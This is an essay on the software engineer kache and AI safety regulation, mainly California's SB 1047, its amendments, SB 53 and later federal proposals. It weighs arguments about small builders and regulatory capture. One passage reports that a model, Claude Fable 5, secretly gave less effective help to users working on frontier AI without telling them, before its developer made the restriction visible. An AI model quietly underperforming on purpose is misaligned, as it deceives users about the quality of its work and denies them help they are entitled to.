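# kache (@yacineMTB) on AI safety regulation and California's SB 1047

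## Who kache is and what he has posted about AI rules

kache (@yacineMTB on X) is the online name of Yacine Brahimi, a software engineer in Ottawa who has worked at the payments company Stripe and at X itself, and who built an image editor called Dingboard. About 297,000 accounts followed him in June 2026. He has posted against limits on who may use or build AI, as have many other programmers and founders on the site.

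That opposition got loud over SB 1047, a California bill of February 2024 that would have made the developers of the largest AI models take safety steps before releasing them. The bill drew little notice at first, but the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recounted that spring in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* that strong objections to it had exploded across Twitter. Three of the objections have persisted since the bill failed: that such rules hurt small builders, that they serve the large AI companies, and that nobody can enforce them. kache is a good test case for the first because he is more or less the kind of small builder it describes. His record on the subject is short, though, and it would be easy to credit him with things that other people in his circle on X have said.

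### A small builder with a large audience

kache left Stripe to make Dingboard, which he described on AI Rebels' *Dingboard ft. Yacine Brahimi*, a podcast episode, as "a free AI powered meme image editor that doesn't suck." The idea came from an annoyance. A diagramming tool that he used for memes started adding a watermark, so he wrote his own. That account comes from TBPN Digest's *Dingboard founder Yacine left X to focus on his meme-making app* (2025), a summary of an interview he gave on 23 June 2025, and it also has the numbers. Dingboard's revenue peaked at around $10,000 a month, on a subscription that cost $12.99. If everyone paid the full monthly price, that is about 770 customers.

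In between, he worked at X. He read every change engineers made to the company's code until X merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the new engineers shipped code faster than he could read it. He admired their pace. He worked remotely, and the company let him go shortly after he declined his manager's request to come into the office. He went back to Dingboard full time.

He doesn't want investors and dismissed the idea of a $15 million institutional round as lame. He says he plans to get rich through a string of small businesses that compound. In 2025, the next one planned was the Dingbot, a disposable lawn robot with 3D-printed parts and a few dollars' worth of components, which customers would rent for $25 a month and replace when it broke. He was also looking into using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, to train robots for single jobs such as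 pulling up dandelions.

kache has the audience of a minor celebrity and the business of a sole trader. Both affect how much weight his complaints about regulation carry, because people hear them and because a rule that fell on small developers would affect him personally, which isn't true of everyone who invokes small developers.

He told the same interviewers that he writes code through his own local server, which passes his requests to several companies' models. He said he uses Google's Gemini for most work, along with Claude, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek, and falls back on a reselling service called OpenRouter. He is a customer of the big AI companies, and none of the projects he described involves training a large model himself. A law restricting who may have an account with those companies could therefore put him out of business, whereas a law about training enormous models would affect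 him only through them.

### The 10^26 line

Most of the legislation that people on X fought about in 2023 and 2024 was of the first sort. It relied on a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a law's duties begin. Training compute is the total number of multiplications and additions used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Compute thresholds are appealing partly because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. One trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens give 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in most of the US proposals.

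It's hard to have intuitions about a number like that, so here is a rough conversion. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, gets through perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second in real use. At that rate 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, and if a chip rents for $2 an hour the bill is around $140 million. Dingboard, at its peak revenue, could have paid that off in a bit more than a thousand years. (Chips get cheaper, and a fixed line therefore catches smaller firms as time passes. But there are a lot of zeros to get through before it catches this one.)

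The figure entered US policy with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training run, how it was protecting the finished model from theft, and the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to go ahead. The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to write a technical definition and update it as needed. The 10^26 threshold applied only until that definition was written.

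People read the order very differently. Mowshowitz, who collected the responses in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, thought it amounted to some requests for government reports plus very mild reporting duties for a few giant corporations, and he found much of the hostile reaction "unhinged." A commenter on his own analysis, *On the Executive Order*, had the opposite complaint, that 10^26 was "extremely high for a reporting requirement," and hoped the government would lower it. The reply was that the backlash would have been bad if the order had immediately affected anyone besides the major labs, and that a much lower line would have been very hard to sell.

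In *Agustin Lebron on the new AI Executive Order*, an email published on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, Lebron (2023) expected the order to speed up AI development. He argued that a company able to build a competitive system just under the order's compute threshold could compete on more equal terms than before, and that the threshold would push researchers towards methods that do more with less compute. He noted that the order did not cap compute and was "just a requirement to register, for now."

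Much of the disagreement is about the "for now." People who take the order as written see paperwork for a handful of companies with nine-figure budgets, while those who expect registration to turn into permission and the threshold to fall see the first step of a licensing system. The second reading has some support in the text, which let an official move the threshold, but nothing in the order would have bound a business like kache's.

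*Regulation & Copyrights*, an article from the software start-up investor Heavybit, notes that Biden's successor rescinded the order within days of taking office. By then, California legislators had written the same number into SB 1047.

What kache has at stake depends partly on whether a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters (its "weights"). An open-weight model isn't necessarily open-source, because the developer may keep the training data and training code private. But its users don't depend on the developer, who can't cut off or change a copy already running on their own machines. A company that serves its model only over the internet can close a customer's account or quietly change what the model will do. DeepSeek, one of the models in kache's set-up, is open-weight, while Claude and Gemini are not.

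### From thresholds to access

By the summer of 2026, the worry on X had shifted from restrictions on training runs to restrictions on accounts, largely because of two events in June. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described how the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had each shown within two weeks that they could restrict what other people do with the most advanced models.

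Anthropic's part most resembles a rule about builders. The company had released a model called Claude Fable 5, and its system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards) disclosed an unusual restriction. When a user asked for help with developing frontier language models, the model would still answer, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", and the user would not be told. Fable 5's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, by contrast, sent the request to a weaker model and displayed a message. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics still objected that a tool should either do what its user asks or tell the user that it won't.

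Within days, Anthropic told Wired that it would make the safeguards visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff." Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a widely read blog on these tools, reproduced the statement on 11 June. He welcomed the change but said he would rather Anthropic dropped the whole category of refusals. No law was involved, since Anthropic wrote the policy itself and chose to keep the restriction but make it visible. But the episode gave developers a concrete example of a supplier deciding what kind of work its customers could do well, and many developers have no practical way to work without such suppliers.

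### The reply to bayeslord

kache's clearest statement on AI rules came a few weeks later. On 24 July 2026 bayeslord, a pseudonymous poster who helped to start the pro-technology movement known as effective accelerationism, predicted where policy was heading: federal licensing of AI, know-your-customer (KYC) rules, and blacklists that AI companies would share with one another. kache replied that this was a "Kill switch where you lose all ability to compete and make money".

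Licensing means that a developer or user needs the government's permission before building or using a model. KYC rules require a provider to verify its users' identities before serving them. Neither permanently cuts anyone off by itself. A person banned by one company can normally switch to another, and kache could do so easily because he already uses several providers and has a fallback. The shared blacklist changes this. If every provider knows its customers' real identities and enforces the same list, a ban from one is a ban from all of them. If using a model also requires a licence, the government could do the same by revoking it. For someone who sells software that he writes with these models, losing access to all of them at once would come close to what kache describes.

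That reconstruction goes beyond his one-sentence reply, which gives a verdict on bayeslord's forecast without spelling out the steps. He also took the forecast as given and was not objecting to the text of any bill. A prediction about federal licensing in 2026 is very different from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that left most developers alone. Someone could consistently believe that shared blacklists would be ruinous and that SB 1047 was harmless.

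He jokes a lot, often while making a serious point, so readers may wonder how literally to take him. When the interviewer asked in 2025 which large companies he might work for, he named the Canadian AI company Cohere, partly because it is closer to Ottawa than California is and partly because its co-founder once wore a Death Grips T-shirt in an interview. The July reply doesn't read as a joke. "Kill switch" is a figure of speech, but the rest of the sentence is a claim about livelihoods that could turn out to be true or false.

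"All" overstates a real loss unless the licensing scheme also covers open-weight models or the blacklist extends to companies that rent out hardware. Otherwise, a blacklisted developer could still download and run an open-weight model and keep some ability to compete, though probably with a weaker model and certainly with more trouble. The largest open-weight models need several expensive chips, so in practice the developer would rent a server, and governments can require cloud companies to check customers' identities too. The Commerce Department proposed such checks for foreign customers in January 2024.

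No post by kache from 2023 to 2025 about SB 1047 or any other AI rule has turned up. Turpentine's *The King of Ding*, an interview of well over an hour, has chapters on Photoshop, spam filters, competition and the decentralization of culture but none on regulation, and the summary of his 2025 interview doesn't mention the subject. This is weak evidence about what he thought at the time, since old posts on X are hard to search and people with accounts like his post a lot. But without a post of his own, his friends' posts are not enough evidence to list him among the bill's opponents.

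In the July reply, kache makes a version of the first of the three arguments. His "you" is anyone who depends on access to other companies' models to earn a living, which describes a one-man software business much better than it describes Google. The harm he names is the one small builders would feel most, though he doesn't say they would suffer more than large ones.

kache at most implies the second argument, that the rules serve the large labs. Losing the ability to compete suggests that somebody else keeps it, but he doesn't say who. He also doesn't accuse any company of wanting the rules for its own benefit, which is the part of the argument that would need evidence.

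He does not make the third argument, that AI rules can't be enforced because models leak, copies spread and users lie about who they are. Many people on his side of the debate do, but it fits poorly with his reply. A kill switch is only frightening if it works, and someone who expects licences and blacklists to end his business is assuming that the government and the AI companies can find him, identify him and keep him out.

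## Do the rules fall on small builders?

SB 1047 created no licences and no blacklist of users. Advocacy groups had pressed its author, the California state senator Scott Wiener, to make companies get a licence before training very large models, but he refused because he didn't want the government deciding who could train what. This account comes from Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, a report on a town hall where he defended the bill. Many critics didn't believe his claim about startups. At first they had some reason to doubt it, because the text Wiener introduced in February 2024 was much looser than the one the legislature passed in August.

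### What the final text required

The bill's final text, held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), put duties on the developer of a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model whose training both took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The developer was whoever did the initial training. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) counted as a developer only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million.

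Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol setting out how it would test for dangerous abilities and what it would do about them. It had to publish the protocol, with some redactions, and follow it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 it would also have needed an outside audit every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

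"Critical harm" was a narrow category. It covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The developer's work had to cause or "materially" enable the harm, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere didn't count.

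The bill left enforcement to the Attorney General. Employees could sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, but the bill gave nobody else a new right to sue, though ordinary negligence suits remained possible, as they are now. Fines on a developer could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $14 million and $42 million if the compute cost $140 million. They applied only if the violation led to injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. In other cases, the Attorney General could ask a court to order the developer to comply.

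The bill had a know-your-customer rule, which was a loose precedent for bayeslord's forecast. The rule applied to operators of computing clusters with roughly tens of thousands of H100 chips, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. It would not have affected someone like kache, who pays for access to finished models.

### What changed between February and August

The first version, California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), addressed the same kinds of harm but defined its scope differently.

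| | February 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP, or performance similar to a 2024 model of that size | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million |
| Fine-tuned copies | No duties for the fine-tuner at any size | Fine-tuner responsible from 3 × 10^25 FLOP if the cost also exceeds $10 million |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, funded by fees | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
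| Developer's paperwork | Certification to the Division, under penalty of perjury when declaring a model safe | Annual statement to the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Legal standard | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or follow a full set of precautions | Reasonable care |

The performance test in the first row was a problem for small builders. Training gets more efficient, so reaching a fixed level of performance costs less every year. If the cost halves annually, which probably understates the decline, matching a model that cost $140 million to train in 2024 would cost about $9 million in 2028, and the February text would have covered the new model. Its developer could have avoided the heavier duties by showing that it performed worse than a model already judged safe, but that required a filing under penalty of perjury. Wiener's office promised in *Senator Wiener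 Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the bill created no new obligations for start-ups, which was true at the time but would have become less true each year as training costs fell.

The $100 million test fixed this. Wiener announced it at the town hall, and the legislature later dropped the performance test as well. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the FLOP thresholds. But as the legal blog Inside Global Tech pointed out, it could not have changed the dollar threshold for training, which would have risen only with inflation. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold to a tenth of its original level, the bill would not have covered a model that cost $20 million to train.

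Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that the law "does not apply to you, at all" if you don't spend $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning such a model, and don't rent out a very large cluster. He then notes one small exception, for some whistleblower protections. His statement accurately describes who had duties under the final text.

### The arithmetic for three builders

A solo developer with one H100, running at the same 4 × 10^14 operations a second as before, would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 7,900 years, to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips would take nine and a half months and, at $2 an hour each, cost the same $140 million or so. At that price, a run that reaches the compute threshold already costs more than $100 million, so the compute figure decides whether a model is covered. If the rental price fell below about $1.44 an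 hour, the run would cost less than $100 million and the model would not be covered.

A start-up might fine-tune an open-weight model on 64 H100s rented for a month, which is a serious project for a small company. That costs about $92,000 and comes to 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/450 of the fine-tuning threshold. Even spending $10 million would not have made the start-up responsible, because that bought only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. It would have had to spend around $42 million.

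Meta was the company most likely to release a covered model openly. By its own figures, its largest open-weight model of 2024, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on just over 15 trillion tokens of text. That works out to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so SB 1047 wouldn't have covered it. The bill would have covered a successor trained with about three times the compute, and Meta would then have had to do everything described above.

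### Small builders and other people's weights

This arithmetic doesn't address the complaint that the law could hurt small builders indirectly. They depend on models that others paid to train. If the law deterred a company like Meta from releasing its weights, the start-up with 64 rented chips would lose the model it builds on, even though it would have no duties under the law.

Jeremy Howard, who helped invent the standard method for fine-tuning language models, made the technical case for this. (Eric Ries, his co-founder at the research company Answer.AI, had endorsed the bill in February.) In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) distinguished releasing a model, which means handing over its weights, from deploying it in a working product. Weights are a list of numbers, and once they are released, anyone can alter them with little computation. His example was Qwen 2,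 a Chinese model that called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. Outsiders fine-tuned it in about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version described the camps and the reports of abuse in them. Since a developer can't foresee every such change, Howard argued, requiring it to show that a model is safe before release amounts to banning the release. Application developers would then have to pay the closed companies for access or fall behind.

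Some of the worry about open models came from the shutdown requirement, because requiring developers to switch off downloaded copies would have amounted to a ban on open weights. The final text limited the requirement to copies the developer controls. Mowshowitz thought critics had this backwards, because open models got a special exemption from a rule everyone else had to follow.

Responsibility for other people's fine-tuning was harder to fix. When Howard wrote in June 2024, Wiener had proposed ending the original developer's liability once someone else had spent 25% of the original compute on fine-tuning. By July, the threshold was instead 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). The August amendments added the $10 million floor. None of these versions would have relieved the original developer of responsibility in Howard's example. A fine-tune using 0.03% of the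 compute of a $140 million model would cost about $42,000, and on Mowshowitz's reading the original developer remained responsible for any fine-tune below $10 million.

The final text of SB 1047 counts a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a $42,000 fine-tune is neither a covered model nor a derivative of one. This looks like a drafting slip, and a nervous developer couldn't have relied on it, because the Attorney General could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm, and courts would have had to construe the bill liberally.

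So the developer of an open model would have remained answerable for cheap modifications by strangers, subject to the standard of reasonable care. Mowshowitz replied that existing law already makes developers answerable, since a company that carelessly releases something that helps cause a catastrophe will be sued and will probably lose. In his view, the bill mainly added published plans and test results that a court could examine, and gave the Attorney General clear standing to sue.

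Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill from the start, thought it added more than that. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that open-source software had developed under broad waivers of liability, with code provided as is and users bearing the risk. The final text voided any contract term that tried to waive or shift liability for violating the act. Ball also noted that developers would have to take reasonable steps against harmful fine-tuning even where those steps made the model worse, with no guidance on how much worse was acceptable. He conceded that if AI models really were becoming that dangerous, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with it, but he didn't think there was enough evidence of that yet.

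Howard's own remedy could have burdened small builders, who are mostly deployers. He wanted the law to regulate deployed systems instead of model releases, and to cover any system whose models had together used more compute than the threshold. A two-person company that put a very large open-weight model into its product would have been regulated, while the company that trained and released the model would have had no duties for doing so. The bill's final text kept its duties on the model's developer.

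### Perjury, fees and vague standards

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, thought that the bill would affect small teams directly. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter about the bill's text before the August amendments, he objected that developers would have to predict a model's possible harms, which leading researchers can't do, and sign the prediction under penalty of perjury. He added that the Frontier Model Division could charge developers fees and change the compute level at which fine-tuning fell under its oversight. A small team might then have to hire an auditor, and open-source contributors with no revenue couldn't afford one.

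His point about a movable threshold was fair for the version of the bill he was describing. The amendments addressed most of it by removing the perjury clause, the Division and its fees, and by writing a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning into the statute. A volunteer project would have had to spend at least that much on computing before it needed an auditor. Ball complained that the new Board of Frontier Models was the old Division under another name, and the board did keep a role in audit rules and safety guidance. But it couldn't have regulated projects that spent less than the statutory minimums.

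Ng also worried that a jury might decide years later, when opinion about AI had shifted, that a developer's precautions had not been reasonable. The amendments didn't remove that risk. They replaced "reasonable assurance", a phrase with little history, with "reasonable care". Courts have long applied that standard to negligence, but nobody had yet applied it to the release of a large model's weights. The amendments also listed what a court should consider, including how a developer's protocol compared with those of its peers.

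Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, raised several of the same points in a letter of 8 August with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The three organizations asked what "reasonable assurance" meant, and said that startups and academics would soon pass the compute threshold. They also thought that the bill's definition of open-source AI left out models released with some restrictions on use. They compared the developer to a word processor company, which can't guarantee that nobody will use its product to type a ransom note. But they praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

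Within weeks the legislature had replaced the phrase they questioned and removed the definition they found too narrow, and the $100 million test addressed the point about startups. The ransom note comparison fit the final text less well, since that text concerned mass casualties and damage on the scale of $500 million and required the model to have contributed materially. Mozilla still warned on 30 August of "serious harms" to the open-source ecosystem, but by then its remaining objection was to the principle that the developer of an open model is responsible for what other people do with it.

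How much that idea would have hurt small builders depends on the model. If Meta's tests had found that a model gave no serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, Meta could have recorded the results and released the weights. If the tests had found such help and no safeguard could deal with it, Meta was supposed to hold the model back under the bill, and the bill's supporters had to accept that small builders would go without it. The contested cases are those in between, where nobody can measure the risk well and a company's lawyers advise against release. There would probably have been some, but SB 1047 never took effect, so there is no record of how many. Smaller open-weight models would have remained available in any case.

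### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate passed it 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Later tallies differ by one vote. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, complained mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote, and a law that did not cover them might give the public a false sense of security. He also worried in general terms about curtailing innovation, and he objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. He never mentioned small firms, start-ups or open source, though some people remember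 the veto as a win for small developers.

Newsom wanted rules to take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A three-person company selling software to hospitals could meet all of those conditions without training a model. A bill that followed his reasoning exactly would have burdened small builders much more than SB 1047. Wiener complained in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

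### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and took effect in January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but drops the $100 million cost test. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers above the threshold that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Dingboard would bring in $120,000 a year if every month matched its best, far below the revenue cutoff.

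Those large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue line has fewer duties. It must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and not punish whistleblowers. An earlier draft, analysed by the California State Assembly's privacy committee in 2025, would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law left them out.

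SB 53 also omits the parts of SB 1047 that most worried Howard and Ball. It doesn't ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, require developers to be able to shut their models down, or hold a developer responsible for other people's fine-tuned versions of its model. A company can publish its weights if it also publishes the required documents.

No case of a small developer struggling with SB 53 had turned up by December 2026. But the law had been in force for only eleven months, and a firm that dropped a project because of it would be hard to spot. Still, the law requires nothing of most small firms. The most likely exception is a start-up with almost no revenue but enough investors' money for a nine-figure training run. It would have to file only the lighter set of reports, which would cost little compared with the computing.

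## Do the rules serve the large labs?

The second argument against AI rules is regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by or for the firms they govern, often to keep out competitors. In this view, large companies help write the rules and bear compliance costs more easily, because those costs are roughly the same whatever a company's size, so smaller rivals drop out or never start. SB 53's lighter reports, for example, cost a start-up little, but Google would barely notice the expense.

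Each of those claims needs different evidence. The claim about costs needs compliance figures and proof that small firms have to pay them, since an exempt firm pays nothing. The claim about who writes the rules needs drafts and letters that show which way a company's requests pushed the text. The claim about rivals needs examples of firms that gave up. Even all of this would not prove motive, because a law can benefit a company that lobbied hard against it. To show that a company wanted a rule because it hurt competitors, one needs evidence such as a request that goes well beyond what the company's stated safety concern would justify.

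### Who wanted SB 1047?

Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups". He had some grounds for this, because the bill still had its performance test. After the August amendments, he conceded that the bill had improved somewhat but complained in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* that the fines could still "bankrupt any individual or small company". He was wrong about the amended bill, which fined only developers above its spending thresholds, in proportion to what they had spent on computing.

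Anjney Midha made the economic case as a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation" and "blatant regulatory capture". He asked whether salaries, data and earlier training runs counted towards the $100 million. He said large companies would use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape the answers. The final text settled most of this by counting only the cost of computing, at market prices.

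Midha has a point about how the compliance burden is distributed, though. Suppose a covered developer needs 20 compliance staff at $400,000 each and a $2 million audit, for a total of $10 million a year. (These figures are invented. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained of "high compliance costs" when it requested a veto, but gave no number.) That adds about 7% to the cost of a single $140 million training run, but only 0.2% for a company that spends $5 billion a year on computing. A company that spends $20 million on training pays nothing. So the burden relative to size is heaviest for a lab just over the threshold for coverage that can afford one enormous training run and not much else. Such a lab could be a serious competitor to OpenAI, but it isn't a small builder.

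Martin Casado, also of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the phrase "Bootleggers and baptists" to the signatories of a statement on extinction risk, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced in *AI #64*. The phrase comes from the economics of Sunday liquor bans, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans increased their sales. Mowshowitz objected that people who attributed every view to money were almost always defenders of open models. One of his examples was an investor who accused a rival of favouring closed models because of a stake in OpenAI, and in the same post said that he favoured open ones because of Hugging Face. If views are judged by financial interest, Andreessen Horowitz's view of the bill is worth no more than anyone else's.

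The bootleggers are hard to identify in the case of SB 1047. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta as the companies that people feared AI regulation would favour. At least three of the five opposed this bill in writing.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that frontier AI needed federal rules "rather than a patchwork of state laws", and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company hadn't criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta's objections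 were more specific. Rob Sherman, one of its privacy executives, wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill required and that it put "unrealistic obligations" on open-source providers, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

The trade groups agreed with them. The Chamber's co-signatories included TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the National Venture Capital Association. They called the bill's know-your-customer rule for computing clusters "industry-killing". OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, all critics of the bill, had registered lobbyists working on it, Fortune (2024) reported. So the supposed monopolist and the investors in its supposed victims were on the same side. (Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all of these labs, did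 say in August that California should probably pass the bill.)

Anthropic is the best candidate for a bootlegger, because it asked for changes, got many of them and then viewed the bill more favorably. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. By 21 August, after amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, Anthropic thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It also described the burden as feasible "for companies like ours", which could lead a suspicious reader to conclude that the bill favored large labs.

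But most of Anthropic's requests would be odd for a company trying to keep others out. It wanted the state to be able to raise the threshold for covered models, and it wanted fine-tuners to take on duties only after spending more than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. It also wanted to delete the know-your-customer rule. Its request to drop a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models looks more self-interested. Anthropic said, correctly, that the section had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but small customers probably had more to gain from uniform prices than Anthropic did.

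Anthropic could also have gained an advantage over other large labs. It had already published a safety policy of the kind the bill required, and it complained to Newsom that some companies still had none. The requirement would have added little work for Anthropic while forcing those companies to catch up. But Google and OpenAI had similar policies, by Anthropic's own account, and they opposed the bill anyway.

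The labs' opposition is strong evidence that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not seek SB 1047, but much weaker evidence about whom the bill would have helped. A company can object to a cost that would hurt its rivals more, or prefer federal regulation to state regulation. The bill would more plausibly have helped the closed labs by discouraging the release of open weights. In Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the complaint about compliance costs "the simple one" and the complaint about liability for other people's modifications "the impactful one". If liability had stopped Meta from releasing its weights, some of the people who build on them would have become paying customers of OpenAI or Anthropic, whether or not either company had wanted the law. Mozilla expressed the same fear in its *Statement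 on SB 1047* (2024), that the bill would further concentrate a field already consolidating around a few companies.

### The federal proposals

OpenAI's wish for federal rules instead of state ones raises the issue of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025, a draft of President Trump's budget bill contained a moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to *AI Legislative Update* (2025). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued against the moratorium in the New York Times. It might have suited some large companies very well, but it would have done so by removing rules, not by requiring anyone to get permission, so this is a different complaint from Chau and Midha's.

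Later that year, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the nearest thing to a licence for models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described how their bill would have forced the most powerful developers to submit models for government testing before release. The bill used the familiar 10^26 threshold, and LegisLetter's *S. 2938* notes that it counted open-source release as deployment. Meta would have had to put a model that large through the programme before publishing its weights, but Meta's customers would not have had to go through it.

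In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The licences it proposes are for auditors. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that a federal official would license these "independent verification organizations", and that large frontier developers would have to hire one to audit them twice a year. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, probably including SB 53. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

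The frontier-model part became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The June draft had covered developers based on revenue, so a lab with billions from investors but no revenue would have been exempt. The new bill gives every developer above the compute threshold some transparency and incident-reporting duties, and uses spending on AI development as well as revenue to set the heavier ones. Only about five companies would reach the top tier, which adds continuous assessment by a licensed auditor. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, promising to spare "the startups and innovators".

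These tiers are close to the opposite of Midha's regressive tax. The large labs would still benefit from having a single national standard in place of several state ones, which is roughly what OpenAI asked for in 2024. Most start-ups would gain little from the change, because the state laws on frontier models don't apply to them.

Two other bills arrived in the same week. Senator Mark Warner's would give the government access to frontier models for testing but no power to block a release, which King & Spalding, a law firm, called "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to throttle or shut them down, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, the day before kache used the words "kill switch" in his reply to bayeslord. He may or may not have had the bill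 in mind. Its switch would turn off a model for everyone, whereas he was worried about losing the ability to compete, which suggests a switch that cuts off one person.

The executive branch came closer to licensing than Congress did. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how Washington shut down Anthropic's most powerful model, Fable 5, in June. Executive Order 14409 lets companies volunteer their frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding, which thought some form of compulsory review might follow. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers and kept the text private. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company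 that has watched the government shut down a competitor's best model may not feel free to decline a request for testing. If so, the companies that need permission are the largest ones. The first to be harmed was Anthropic, the lab people most often accuse of wanting regulation.

The licensing that bayeslord forecast has partial counterparts in the licences for auditors and the pressure on developers. As their sponsors and outside lawyers describe them, none of these proposals requires a provider to check an ordinary customer's identity or share a list of banned users. Those two requirements were the part of the forecast that would have hurt kache, and they were also the furthest from any published text.

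### The open-weights letter

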